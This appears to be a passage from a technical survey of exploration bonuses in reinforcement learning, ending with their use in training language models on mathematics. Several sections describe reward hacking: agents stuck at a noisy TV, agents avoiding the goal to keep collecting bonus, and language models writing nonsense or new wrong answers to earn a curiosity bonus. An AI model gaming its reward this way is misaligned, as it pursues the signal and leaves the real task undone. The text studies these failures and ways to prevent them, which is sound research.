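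Forbes and colleagues also tested a task that needs no bonus, in which the agent walks along a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. An agent without a bonus found the best path in around 500 episodes, while an agent with RND took about 4,000 to earn similar rewards. Both versions of GRM with D = 1 reached the best path in all ten runs. On a longer cliff, meant to make exploration harder, the agent without a bonus still finished among the best, so that test provides little evidence about whether the corrected bonuses help.

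### Correcting the bonus action by action

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that PBIM broke down in Montezuma's Revenge. Episodes there can last 4,500 steps, so with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the first step can require a deduction of about 4 × 10¹⁹ at the last. The agent soon learned to stand still and never earned any task reward, with or without normalization.

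Their new method, ADOPS, drops the requirement that the bonuses cancel. It uses separate estimates of the task return and the bonus return that the agent can expect under its current policy. For each action it calculates a limit:

limit = V_task − Q_task + V_bonus − γV_bonus(s′)

V_task and V_bonus are the expected task and bonus returns from the current state, Q_task is the expected task return if the agent takes this action first, and V_bonus(s′) is the expected bonus return from the next state. If the action is worse for the task than the current policy, ADOPS cuts any bonus above the limit to just below it. If the action is at least as good, ADOPS raises any bonus below the limit to the limit. An action is then worse than the current policy under the combined reward exactly when it is worse for the task.

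With γ = 0.99, an agent that always chooses the Desk has an expected task return of 20. Watching the TV once and then returning to the Desk gives 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. The Desk no longer earns a bonus, so the TV's bonus must stay below the difference, 0.2. A prediction-error bonus of 0.9 shrinks to just under 0.2, and the agent stays at the Desk.

An agent that always watches the TV is harder to switch to the Desk. ADOPS raises the Desk's bonus from 0 to 0.7, which together with the task reward of 0.2 matches the TV's 0.9. The agent then has no reason to prefer the Desk, but trying it even occasionally breaks the tie in the Desk's favour. The proof therefore assumes that training ends only in "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives a policy that is preferable under any mixture of the two. This seems reasonable for an algorithm that keeps experimenting,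 but the 1999 theorem needs no such assumption about the training algorithm.

In return, ADOPS works without episodes and allows bonuses that no potential can produce. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward doubles every return and so leaves the best policy unchanged, but PBIM or GRM would cancel it. ADOPS uses estimates of the task return to determine which bonuses are safe, so it does not contradict the converse that Ng and colleagues proved.

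The proof also assumes that those estimates are exact, and early in training they are poor. A variant called ADOPES therefore phases the corrections in gradually. Forbes and colleagues compared both with RND and three older methods in Montezuma's Revenge:

- GRM worked best with D = 1, but still scored significantly below plain RND.
- PIES, which reduced the bonus weight to zero by the middle of training, did well at first. Its score then fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered.
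- PBIM earned nothing, in one run of each version.
- ADOPS and ADOPES both beat PIES clearly over 20 runs. ADOPES also beat plain RND (p = 0.038).

The advantage over RND is modest evidence because the team compared many methods. The failures of GRM and PBIM are more informative, because both methods are proven to preserve the optimum, yet both learned less than the agent whose bonus has no such proof.

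### A potential on everything the agent has seen

Lidayan and colleagues keep the potential-based form but define φ on the agent's learning history h, meaning every state, action and reward so far:

bonus = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1))

The potential can be the number of places the agent has visited or the accuracy of its model, so the bonus can reward learning.

Their framework treats learning as a decision problem called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Each state combines the physical state with the history, and each policy is a whole learning algorithm, because a learning algorithm uses the history to choose each action. The best algorithm for a given range of possible environments has the highest expected return over its lifetime, including the time it spends learning.

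A caterpillar example shows what such an algorithm does. The caterpillar sits on a weed that gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush gives 150 per step with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and each trip between them reduces the reward by 5. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed yields a return of 420. Moving to the bush and staying there whatever it finds yields 280 on average, but checking the bush and going back if it is empty yields about 600. An agent that accounts for future learning when it plans will therefore check the bush. Lidayan and colleagues argue that common algorithms miss this strategy because they choose actions as if their beliefs would never change.

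Their first theorem shows that, for such lifetime planning, any algorithm that is optimal with a bonus that is potential-based on the history is also optimal without it. The proof uses the same cancelling sum, which leaves only the starting potential. This form is also necessary for the guarantee. If some step gives a bonus that is Δ more than any potential can account for, one can build an environment in which the alternative action yields Δ/2 more task reward, but the bonus leads the agent to choose the worse action.

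This theorem applies directly to meta-learning, in which an outer program trains the learning algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues tested it on two-armed bandits in which one arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The trained agent had ten pulls to find and use the better arm. Without a bonus, the outer program at first produced agents that switched arms too much, and corrected this only slowly.

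The team then set φ to the number of times the agent had pulled the first arm that paid out. Meta-learning became faster and still found the best strategy. When they used the same number directly as a bonus, the agent learned to stay with the first winning arm even when it was the bad one, and never reached optimal performance.

### When the learner does not plan ahead

The second theorem covers ordinary learning algorithms, which look for the policy with the highest return in an episode and ignore how their own learning will change later bonuses. If φ has an upper bound and never falls during training, then for any tolerance ε there is a point in training after which every policy that maximizes the combined return has a task return within ε of the best possible.

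The proof starts from the sum over an episode of N steps that begins at training step t:

combined return = task return − φ(h_t) + γ^N φ(h_(t+N))

All policies share the starting potential φ(h_t), so the bonus can favour a policy only by raising φ before the episode ends. Because φ never falls and has an upper bound, it must level off. Once φ can rise by less than ε, the bonus can no longer make up for a loss of task reward greater than ε. The result is approximate, like the earlier bound for small bonuses, and does not establish how long φ takes to level off. It also assumes episodes of equal length, so when an episode ends early the program must add the bonuses for the missing steps.

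In the simpler of two experiments that tested such bonuses, an agent had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 at every pull, and φ was the number of different levers it had tried. With γ = 0.9, pulling a new lever always gave 0.9 more bonus than pulling one it had already tried. On average over 32 runs, the agent tried more levers than an agent without a bonus and settled on the rewarding lever. An alternative bonus, which rewarded variety in recent pulls, kept the agent switching between the rewarding lever and useless ones.

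The other experiment used Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 point per step until the car reaches the goal. Lidayan and colleagues compared three uses of the car's distance from the valley floor:

- As a plain bonus, distance got the car further uphill early in training. The final policy avoided the goal, because reaching it would have ended the supply of bonus.
- As a potential on the current state, distance did no harm but did not help either. The team suspects that the car lost too much bonus whenever it rolled back, which it has to do to gain speed.
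- As a potential on the history, they used a smoothed version of the greatest distance so far. Rolling back no longer lowered the potential, and the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus.

Each result is an average of ten runs. The history potential preserved the optimum and helped, but the designers had to know that distance in either direction was worth rewarding.

### Whether the bonus should expire with the episode

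Lidayan and colleagues object to PBIM cancelling all bonuses at the end of each episode. An agent's knowledge stays useful in later episodes, so a potential that measures the value of information should not drop to zero when an episode ends. Their bandit experiment sets φ to zero after the tenth pull, but the agent's lifetime also ends then, so its knowledge has no further use.

Forbes and colleagues do not answer the objection in their 2025 paper, although ADOPS no longer needs the deduction. One possible reply is that the deduction gives an exact guarantee from the first episode, while a potential that carries over gives only an approximate one at some unknown later time. But the objection still holds for the incentive. Suppose a detour slightly reduces reward now and reveals a shortcut for all later episodes. An agent that has fully learned about PBIM's deduction gains nothing from the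 detour within the episode, so it has no reason to take it, whereas a potential that carries over would still reward the discovery.

### Counting different pictures

In the Desk and TV example, let φ be the number of different pictures the agent has seen, with γ = 0.99 and β = 1. After k pictures, the next step gives:

- Desk: 0.2 − 0.01k
- TV with a familiar picture: −0.01k
- TV with a new picture: 0.99 − 0.01k

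The term −0.01k appears in the bonus for every option, so it does not affect the choice. A new picture adds γ = 0.99 to the bonus, so the agent gives up 0.2 of task reward to see it.

With ten pictures, a learner that compares only these immediate rewards watches while the chance of a new picture is above about 0.202. It therefore leaves after seeing eight different pictures, like the agent whose bonus restarts every episode, but it loses about 2.9 units of task reward only once. If it saw all ten, φ would stop growing and the two options would differ only in task reward.

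If the TV never repeats a picture, the learner gains 0.99 per view and gives up 0.2, so it keeps watching forever. After 99 pictures the bonus for watching is no longer positive, but by then the Desk's bonus is even lower. The second theorem does not rule this out because φ has no upper bound.

An agent that accounts for its own future learning when it plans reaches the opposite conclusion. One more picture raises φ by 1 permanently, which lowers every later bonus by 0.01. These reductions have a discounted sum of 0.01 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 0.99, which exactly cancels the bonus for the new picture. The choice then depends only on the task reward, so the agent goes to the Desk. The first theorem holds here even though φ grows without limit, because φ rises by at most 1 per step while γ^T shrinks exponentially.

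Capping φ at 100 would make the simple learner leave the TV after 100 pictures, with a loss of 20 units of task reward. But if the same count also covered the rest of the environment, those pictures would use up the whole discovery bonus, leaving none for finding a new room.

### Converting curiosity

Lidayan and colleagues show how to rebuild prediction-error curiosity as a potential-based bonus. The raw error is a poor potential for an ordinary learner because it rises when the agent watches the TV and falls when the agent looks away. They replace it with two potentials that reward different things.

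One potential depends only on the current state. It is the error of a fixed model, much like RND with its predictor frozen, and it draws the agent toward unfamiliar places. The 1999 theorem ensures that the agent gains nothing by staying in front of the TV, even if the error is highest there. The other potential is the best accuracy the agent's learned model has reached on a fixed set of transitions, so it rewards the agent for improving the model. This potential never falls, and watching random pictures cannot raise it for long because no model can predict them.

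The team tested the idea in a row of eight positions with a reward at the far end. A "watch TV" action moved the agent at random between the second and third positions. Once the ordinary curiosity bonus averaged 1 or more per viewing, the agent reliably ended up watching TV. On average over 20 runs, an agent with the converted bonus reached the reward sooner than one with no bonus and kept returning to it. Each of the two potentials also worked on its own.

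The experiment is a good check on safety but a weaker one on exploration, because the potential already points toward the reward. The researchers wrote the fixed model by hand, with an error of 0 at the start, 1 at the next three positions and 3 at the last four. In a larger task, a designer would have to refresh the model and the set of transitions periodically to keep the bonus from running out. Lidayan and colleagues allow this between episodes, provided the set stays fixed long enough for the accuracy to level off.

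### Safety without speed

Bahrpeyma stresses that these theorems identify bonuses that leave the solution unchanged, but do not establish that the bonuses help an agent find it. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for agents that keep a table of action values and choose by comparing them, a fixed potential-based bonus has the same effect as removing the bonus and starting each state's action values at φ(s). This helps if φ resembles the true value of each state, but can slow learning if φ is misleading.

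With neural networks, adding a constant to φ can change how well the bonus works, even though theory treats the constant as irrelevant because it shifts every policy's return equally. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which such a shift had a measurable effect.

The guarantee can also remove the push to explore. An agent that fully foresees the cancellation behaves exactly as it would without a bonus. The caterpillar that plans through its own learning doesn't need a bonus, but an agent that cannot plan that way still needs a reason to visit the bush. PBIM gives it one only until it learns about the deduction. Forbes and colleagues saw this drawback in the key-and-door task with a weaker bonus and γ = 0.99, where the agent gained nothing by dawdling and the plain bonus was already harmless. The agent converged after 1.46 million steps with the plain bonus and 1.67 million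 with normalized PBIM, both much faster than the 2.95 million it took with no bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the PBIM agent may have learned to ignore the bonus before it had solved the task.

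## Keeping the bonus out of the final policy

A potential-based bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged because of its mathematical form. A designer can also use a bonus that distorts the task and rely on the training procedure to keep the distortion out of the final policy. Such procedures require extra computation or tuning, so they are worthwhile only if ordinary bonuses do real harm.

### Little gain across Atari

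Many bonuses became known for their results on Montezuma's Revenge. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tested four of them on 60 Atari games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), using the same learning algorithm (Rainbow) and 200 million frames of training each time. They compared RND, ICM and pseudo-counts from two density models, CTS and PixelCNN, with plain ε-greedy exploration, after tuning each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge.

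In that game, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy. In six other games considered hard to explore, no bonus visibly beat ε-greedy, and ε-greedy clearly won in Gravitar. Across all the games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by about as much in others. The table shows some of the largest differences after 50 million frames.

| Game | ε-greedy | CTS pseudo-count | RND | ICM |
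|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 1,161 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 949 | 320 | 12,156 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 | 3,332 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 6,505 | 2,087 | 5,840 |
| Robotank | 62 | 5 | 62 | 61 |
| Elevator Action | 55,982 | 0 | 66,996 | 58,349 |

Tuning on a single hard game might have made the bonuses too strong for easier ones, so Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and the CTS pseudo-count on five other games. Scores rose in those five, but the bonuses still added little in other games. Training for a billion frames did not help in the hard games, except for RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

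Bellemare and colleagues had earlier found that their pseudo-count bonus beat no bonus across 60 games, but with an older learning algorithm. Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often, and Taïga and colleagues suggest that this may reduce the benefit of adding a bonus. Their RND agent also lacked other techniques that Burda and colleagues had used with RND. Stronger agents have since beaten all these scores, but the comparison still isolates the effect of the bonus because everything else stayed the same. It does not show why a score fell. The agent may have pursued the bonus at the expense of the game's own reward, or the changing bonus may have disrupted its learning.

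Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, found much the same with another learning algorithm, PPO. Across 61 games, an agent with RND beat one trained on task reward alone with probability 0.49. RND was far ahead in Montezuma's Revenge and far behind in James Bond. Changing the bonus weight for all games would not have solved the problem, because a bonus about as large as the task reward greatly improved RND's score in James Bond but lowered it in Yars' Revenge.

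Waiting for the bonus to fade may not work either. In *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tracked the RND bonus during training on two robot tasks. The bonus never approached zero when a simulated hand had to move an object, and it rose when a four-legged robot explored a large maze. They don't explain the rise, but it could happen if the agent got better at reaching unfamiliar places.

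### Shrinking the weight on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to reduce β on a preset schedule during training. Fu, Peng and Lee (2023), in *Go Beyond Imagination*, multiply β by 1 − ρ at every step, where ρ is the decay rate. Their bonus includes a visit count, but they found that the count alone made the bonus fade too slowly in mazes that changed every episode.

In a maze of twelve rooms, ρ was set to 8 × 10⁻⁷, which halves β about every 870,000 steps. When β halved every 690,000 steps instead, the bonus sometimes became negligible before the agent had found the goal, and the agent struggled to learn. When β halved every 1.4 million steps, too much bonus remained late in training, which slowed learning. The rate that was too fast was about twice the rate that was too slow. Across twelve tasks, the chosen rates differed by a factor of 30. Each rate was chosen to make the bonus nearly zero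 by the end of training, which required a good estimate of how long the task would take to learn.

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, also report that many decay rates prevented learning or greatly reduced the return. For count-based bonuses, they changed the rate by adding between 0.01 and 100 to the count at each visit. But if the count starts at zero, this only rescales the bonus, because adding c per visit gives 1/√(cn) after n visits, which is 1/√c times the usual 1/√n. Their tests with prediction-error bonuses are better evidence about decay because they varied how fast the network that computes the bonus learned.

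A schedule can still beat a constant weight. In Chen and colleagues' Atari tests, RND with a steadily shrinking weight did better overall than ordinary RND. But PIES, the schedule that Forbes and colleagues tested in Montezuma's Revenge, lost its early gains as the weight approached zero. Bahrpeyma's list of unresolved problems still includes how the speed of reward changes relates to the learner's stability.

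A schedule that shrinks β toward zero can guarantee that the agent eventually leaves any television whose bonus is bounded, even one that never repeats a picture. In the Desk and TV example, suppose β starts at 1 and shrinks at Fu and colleagues' rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ per step, while the TV's prediction error stays at 0.9. The agent returns to the Desk when β falls below 2/9. By then it has taken about 1.9 million steps and lost 376,000 units of task reward. If the TV shows static with an error of 588, the return takes about 10 million steps.

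Shrinking β, like using any small β, helps only if the agent has already found the task reward.

### Two policies that share data

Schäfer and colleagues train two policies at once. An exploration policy acts in the environment and learns from the task reward plus the bonus. An exploitation policy learns from the same experience, using only the task reward. After training, the designer keeps only the exploitation policy.

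The difficulty is that this policy learns from actions that another policy chose. In the version that uses an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside an estimate of its return, the program corrects for this by weighting each action:

weight = probability under the exploitation policy / probability under the exploration policy

If the exploitation policy takes an action with probability 0.9 but the exploration policy takes it with probability 0.01, each example of that action gets a weight of 90. A few such examples can then dominate an update and make learning unstable. Another version uses Q-learning, which doesn't need these weights.

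Schäfer and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of small task. DeepSea is a grid in which only one sequence of moves leads to the reward. In Hallway, the agent must walk to a goal and stay there, although the corridor may continue beyond it. Staying at the goal conflicts with searching for new places, so this task should benefit most from separate policies. The table gives average returns over 100,000 episodes with a count-based bonus. The Hallway labels give the distance to the goal and the number of cells beyond it.

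| Task | One actor-critic policy | Two policies, actor-critic | Two policies, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DeepSea 14 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea 20 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSea 24 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| DeepSea 30 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Hallway 10, 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| Hallway 10, 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| Hallway 20, 0 | 0.61 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
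| Hallway 20, 20 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Hallway 30, 0 | −0.33 | 0.55 | −0.17 |
| Hallway 30, 30 | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Separation helped the actor-critic agent in the longest hallways but often hurt it in DeepSea, and the Q-learning version failed in every hallway. The clearer benefit was that performance depended less on the bonus weight. In DeepSea 10, both versions came close to the best return for almost every weight between 0.01 and 100. In Hallway, all methods still failed when the weight was very large or very small.

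Schäfer and colleagues attribute the unstable results to the exploration and exploitation policies diverging. Adding a penalty for the difference between them made returns steadier. However, an exploitation policy that must resemble the exploration policy may also take its detours. They also tried training the exploration policy on the bonus alone. That policy never earned high returns, but the exploitation policy still solved DeepSea 10. The exploitation policy did worse in a harder hallway.

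The basic design remains in use, for instance in Keller and colleagues' 2026 comparison of bonuses.

### Retraining after exploration ends

Mark and colleagues wait until exploration is over, then use only the task reward to train a new policy from scratch on everything the agent has recorded. In most of their experiments, the data also included earlier recordings, such as demonstrations of the task.

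The new policy cannot try out actions during training, so it needs a "pessimistic" learning algorithm, which avoids actions that the data do not cover. An ordinary algorithm may overestimate the value of such an action, and no new experience would correct the error. Mark and colleagues confirmed this on the robot maze and the object-moving task. With the same data, a pessimistic algorithm called IQL learned a useful policy, while the ordinary algorithm TD3 failed because its value estimates diverged.

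The gains were largest on two simulated walking tasks in which the robot started with no recorded data and received a reward only for reaching a goal. The table gives success rates over five runs.

| Robot | No bonus | RND bonus | RND bonus, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged ant | 0% | 18% | 48% |
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 37% | 98% |

In some runs, the retrained policy reached the goal even though the exploration policy did not. Retraining also used successful steps more often than they occurred in the data, so removing the bonus may not explain the whole gain. To better isolate the bonus's effect, Mark and colleagues trained another new policy from scratch on the same data but left the bonus in the reward. It did much worse than the one trained on task reward alone, so starting from scratch could not account for the improvement.

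Exploring with RND and then retraining raised IQL's average score from 66.7 to 84.3 on six standard tasks with a robot hand or a simulated kitchen. Results on harder exploration tasks were less consistent. The score rose from 0 to 21 in the robot maze when recordings near the goal were removed, but a rival method without a bonus scored 29. Retraining also adds computation, and its results can depend on the pessimistic algorithm's settings.

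### Letting the task return set the weight

Chen and colleagues developed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which adjusts the bonus weight automatically. The aim is to maximize the combined return subject to a constraint:

task return of the mixed policy = best possible task return

The mixed policy is the one that also learns from the bonus. Since nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward and uses its return instead. The mixed policy then maximizes

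(1 + α) × task return + bonus return

where α is never negative. The program updates α in proportion to the gap between the two policies:

new α = old α + step size × (task return of task policy − task return of mixed policy)

When the mixed policy does worse on the task than the task policy, α rises and the bonus matters less. Otherwise, α stays the same or falls, and a lower α allows more exploration.

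The two policies take turns collecting data for the other to learn from, and they switch when the current stage stops making progress. This saves data, but the calculation assumes that the policies stay similar, so EIPO limits how far each update can move them apart.

In the Desk and TV example, suppose the task policy has settled at the Desk while the mixed policy stays at the TV for its prediction error of 0.9. The gap in task return is 20 for γ = 0.99, so α rises. Once α exceeds 3.5, the Desk is worth more than 4.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 per step, so the mixed policy moves there too. The designer doesn't need to know the task reward or the noise level in advance.

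Across the 61 Atari games, EIPO with RND beat an agent trained on task reward alone with probability 0.65, compared with 0.49 for ordinary RND. EIPO with RND beat the shrinking schedule with probability 0.59. In most games α rose during training, but in some it fell, which a schedule that only shrinks the bonus cannot reproduce. In Carnival, α fell late in training and the score jumped.

Chen and colleagues also tested a version of Schäfer and colleagues' two-policy method that kept the policies close but did not compare their task returns. It did no better against the task-only agent than RND with normalized task rewards, so the constraint on task returns seems to matter more than having two separate policies. On the games where RND helps, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than RND's, but the uncertainty is far too large to establish a difference.

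These results do not guarantee that the bonus never lowers the task return. EIPO enforces the constraint only approximately, and the task policy may itself be poor. In preliminary tests with ICM instead of RND, the gains were less consistent.

### When the data come from the television

Separate policies solve the Desk and TV example. The exploration policy may watch the TV for a million steps, but the final policy can still learn that the Desk gives a reward of 0.2 if the exploration policy tries it a few times. The agent still loses task reward during training, which matters if it is already doing real work.

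Suppose the only task reward is at a goal 100 steps away, and the exploration policy stops at the TV before finding the goal. Every recorded task reward is then zero, so the rewards can't train the exploitation policy to prefer any action. Reweighting or retraining can't recover a route the agent never took. Pessimistic training may even favour the TV, because the data cover it best. EIPO fails too, since both policies earn zero and there is no gap between them to raise α.

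Chen and colleagues tested a case between these extremes in a small grid world. A goal at the top of the map gave a reward of 1 for every step the agent spent there. Dots in a corridor at the bottom moved to random positions at the start of each episode, so RND kept rewarding the agent for looking at them. On average over five runs, the RND agent did worse than an agent with no bonus, while EIPO did better than both. Its α fell at first and rose after the agent had found the goal. But the goal was close enough that the agent without a bonus found it in at least some runs. If an agent can't find the goal without a bonus, the bonus has to keep it moving past the noisy TV.

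## Exploration bonuses in language-model training

Rare rewards are also a problem for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In a common form of training, the model receives a mathematics question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. A program checks the answer and returns a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 or −1 if it is wrong. Most of the work below uses a method called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question, often eight, and calculates

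advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight responses are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Better answers, but fewer kinds

This training tends to narrow the range of solutions a model tries. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k responses is correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, extended a GRPO run from 120 to 260 steps. The average accuracy of a single response rose from 40.5% to 41.0%, but average pass@k, with k between 8 and 256, fell from 65.8% to 61.6%.

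In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found the same narrowing on the training questions themselves. They compared a model in training with its untrained version, giving both the same number of attempts. The model in training solved questions faster at first but solved fewer in the end. It also gave fewer distinct answers to questions it had never solved, even though those questions provided no learning signal. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones.

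### What counts as new in a text

For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far. An action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the same text with that token added. The environment contains no noisy TV, because the chosen token fully determines the next state and the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

A language model can act as its own noisy TV. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens, so nearly every response is new. The model can write an unlikely string in response to any prompt, and that string will be surprising.

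Choosing the size of the bonus is easier in language-model training than in a video game, because the designer knows the reward for a correct answer and each response is rewarded only once. If the bonus is always smaller than the difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer, no wrong answer can earn more than a correct one. However, nonsense that collects the bonus can still earn more on average than an honest attempt that rarely succeeds.

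### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues count only final answers, because many lines of reasoning lead to the same one. Even with many samples, the untrained model gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. The bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. A model could get this bonus by ending the same reasoning with a new number, so Song and colleagues leave the final answer's tokens out of the update.

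The 1/√N decay requires no assumption about the neural network, because the program counts actual answers. But the bonus decays separately for each answer, and there are unlimited possible wrong numerical answers.

The bonus helped models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it encourages models to repeat wrong answers too often. An agent must sample a random reward many times to learn its average, but checking an answer once is enough to learn whether it is correct. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus when its count is below 4 and a penalty when it is above 4. This version gave the best test results in most settings with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on competition mathematics.

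Another version penalizes answers that occur more than once in the current batch, without counting answers from earlier ones. On unsolved questions, training with it produced 5.4 different answers per eight responses, compared with 4.8 for GRPO. It also preserved pass@k better for large k but solved fewer training questions than the historical count. This penalty never fades, but a model could avoid it by giving the same eight distinct wrong answers every time.

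Song and colleagues also prove a regret bound for a simplified bandit with m possible answers. If learning from one line of reasoning carries over to all others with the same answer, the bound over T tries grows as √(mT ln T), regardless of the number of lines of reasoning. Without this assumption, regret can grow with that number. The bandit has only one question, so it doesn't capture how narrowing spreads from one question to another, which they observed in real models.

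### A bonus for the model's own surprise

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to count whole responses by hashing the model's internal representation of each one. Most responses fell into the same or neighboring hash cells, so the counts barely distinguished different lines of reasoning.

CDE, short for curiosity-driven exploration, instead uses signals from the model itself. One is the average surprise of a response. If the model gave probability pₜ to the t-th of the T tokens it wrote, then

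B = −(1/T) Σ ln pₜ

Dai and colleagues call this a perplexity bonus. The combined reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, α scales the surprise, and κ = 3. With the weight ω at 1, the bonus is at most 1/3, so a wrong answer earns at most −2/3 and a correct one at least 1.

On hard questions, nonsense can still earn more reward than an honest attempt. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and is too familiar to earn a bonus, its expected reward is 2p − 1. When p is less than 1/6, this is below the −2/3 that nonsense earns.

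GRPO's normalization weakens the cap further. If all eight responses are wrong, and four earn a bonus of 0.1 and four a bonus of 0.2, their advantages are −1 and +1, as large as if four of the responses had been correct. Dai and colleagues prove, for a simplified update, that the bonus penalizes confident wrong answers most. Their proof also implies that the most surprising wrong answers lose the least probability and can gain some when every response is wrong.

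The perplexity bonus does not fade by itself, because it measures the randomness of the model's own writing. Dai and colleagues therefore reduce ω during training. They compared several schedules on Qwen3-4B-Base, using average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Bonus weight | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus (GRPO) | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Linear decay | 48.7% |
| Cosine decay | 49.7% |
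| High at first, then abruptly removed | 50.6% |

The best schedule raised pass@16 on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, from 41.9% to 48.5%. This is a gain of about two questions, since the exam has only 30.

### Disagreement about the reward

CDE's other bonus requires a training method with a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a partial response. CDE gives the critic several output heads, trains each on a random fraction ζ of the data, and rewards the model where the heads' predictions disagree. With 16 heads, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, while two heads made almost no difference. The disagreement fell steadily during training without a schedule, and was lower on training questions than on unfamiliar ones.

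Dai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the disagreement approaches

√((1 − ζ)/ζ) × σ × √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

Here φ is a list of features of the state and action, σ measures the noise in the returns, and Λ summarizes the features seen so far. The last factor generalizes 1/√n, so the theorem links the bonus to counts and implies that it decays.

The theorem's assumptions do not hold for a large model in training. They are that returns are linear in fixed features, noise is independent, the data cover every direction of the feature space and, in effect, the number of heads is unlimited. A language model's features and data both change as it learns. The formula also gives zero when ζ = 1, because every head then fits the same data. Dai and colleagues used ζ = 1 with two and four heads, so any disagreement between heads in those runs must have come from something outside the theorem, such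 as different starting weights.

### Pseudo-counts with filters

Zhang and colleagues' method, MERCI, attaches a coin-flip network to a second copy of the language model. The network estimates an inverse count, 1/n, for the text up to each token. MERCI sums these estimates over the response and takes the square root. A hundred tokens, each with an inverse count of 1, would give 10, whereas summing 1/√n would give 100 and reward length much more strongly. MERCI's code also divides the sum by the length of the response.

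The network gave high values to unusual reasoning, but also to Python code and specialized terms. MERCI filters the bonus in three stages. For mathematics, it keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest values in each response, then drops isolated tokens. Finally, it removes material unrelated to the problem, such as needless code, meaningless repetition and rare characters.

Adding MERCI to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average single-response accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.2%. Adding it to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, raised accuracy from 42.2% to 44.9%. Without the last filter, accuracy under GRPO fell to 38.9%, lower than with no bonus. The method therefore depends on the designer to foresee which kinds of irrelevant text will earn a bonus.

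MERCI also improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at writing database queries. On the Spider benchmark, which the model had not trained on, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GRPO to 78.0%. But pass@16 was 94.6% before training, 82.9% after GRPO and 85.6% with MERCI, so the bonus recovered less than a quarter of the drop.

A coin-flip network's raw bonus falls as visit counts rise, but MERCI standardizes the bonus within each group of responses, which can cancel the decay, as rescaling can for RND. Only the weight on the bonus is certain to decrease. It follows a cosine schedule that reaches a tenth of the maximum weight at step 200, but the main GRPO runs on mathematics stopped at step 120, when the weight was still about 44% of its maximum.

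A cap prevents MERCI's bonus from outweighing the checker's result. The bonus can increase a positive advantage by at most half, or shrink a negative one toward zero by at most half. When all eight responses are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the cap removes the bonus in the case where it would be most useful to GRPO.

### Rewarding the response that stands out

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, average the model's internal representation over each response to get a feature vector h. The bonus, called RepExp, is

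hᵀM⁻¹h, with M = λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ

where the sum runs over the responses in the group and λ is a small constant. Suppose seven of eight responses have the same features and the eighth has entirely different ones. If each vector has length 1, the seven get a bonus of about 1/7 each and the eighth gets about 1.

The bonus always lies between 0 and 1. It does not fade, because the program builds a new matrix M for every batch. Like an episodic bonus, it rewards a response for differing from its neighbors, even if the model has written it many times before.

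Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct did as well on AIME 2024 in 80 attempts when trained with RepExp as it did in 256 when trained with GRPO. For large k, GRPO lowered pass@k below the untrained model's level, while RepExp preserved or improved it. In separate tests, Tuyls and colleagues used the bonus to choose among finished responses without further training. This helped most models but could hurt weak ones. It also failed when they made sampling much more random. They suspect the added randomness produced incoherent responses that looked new but were no more likely to be correct.

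### Useful and meaningless rare tokens

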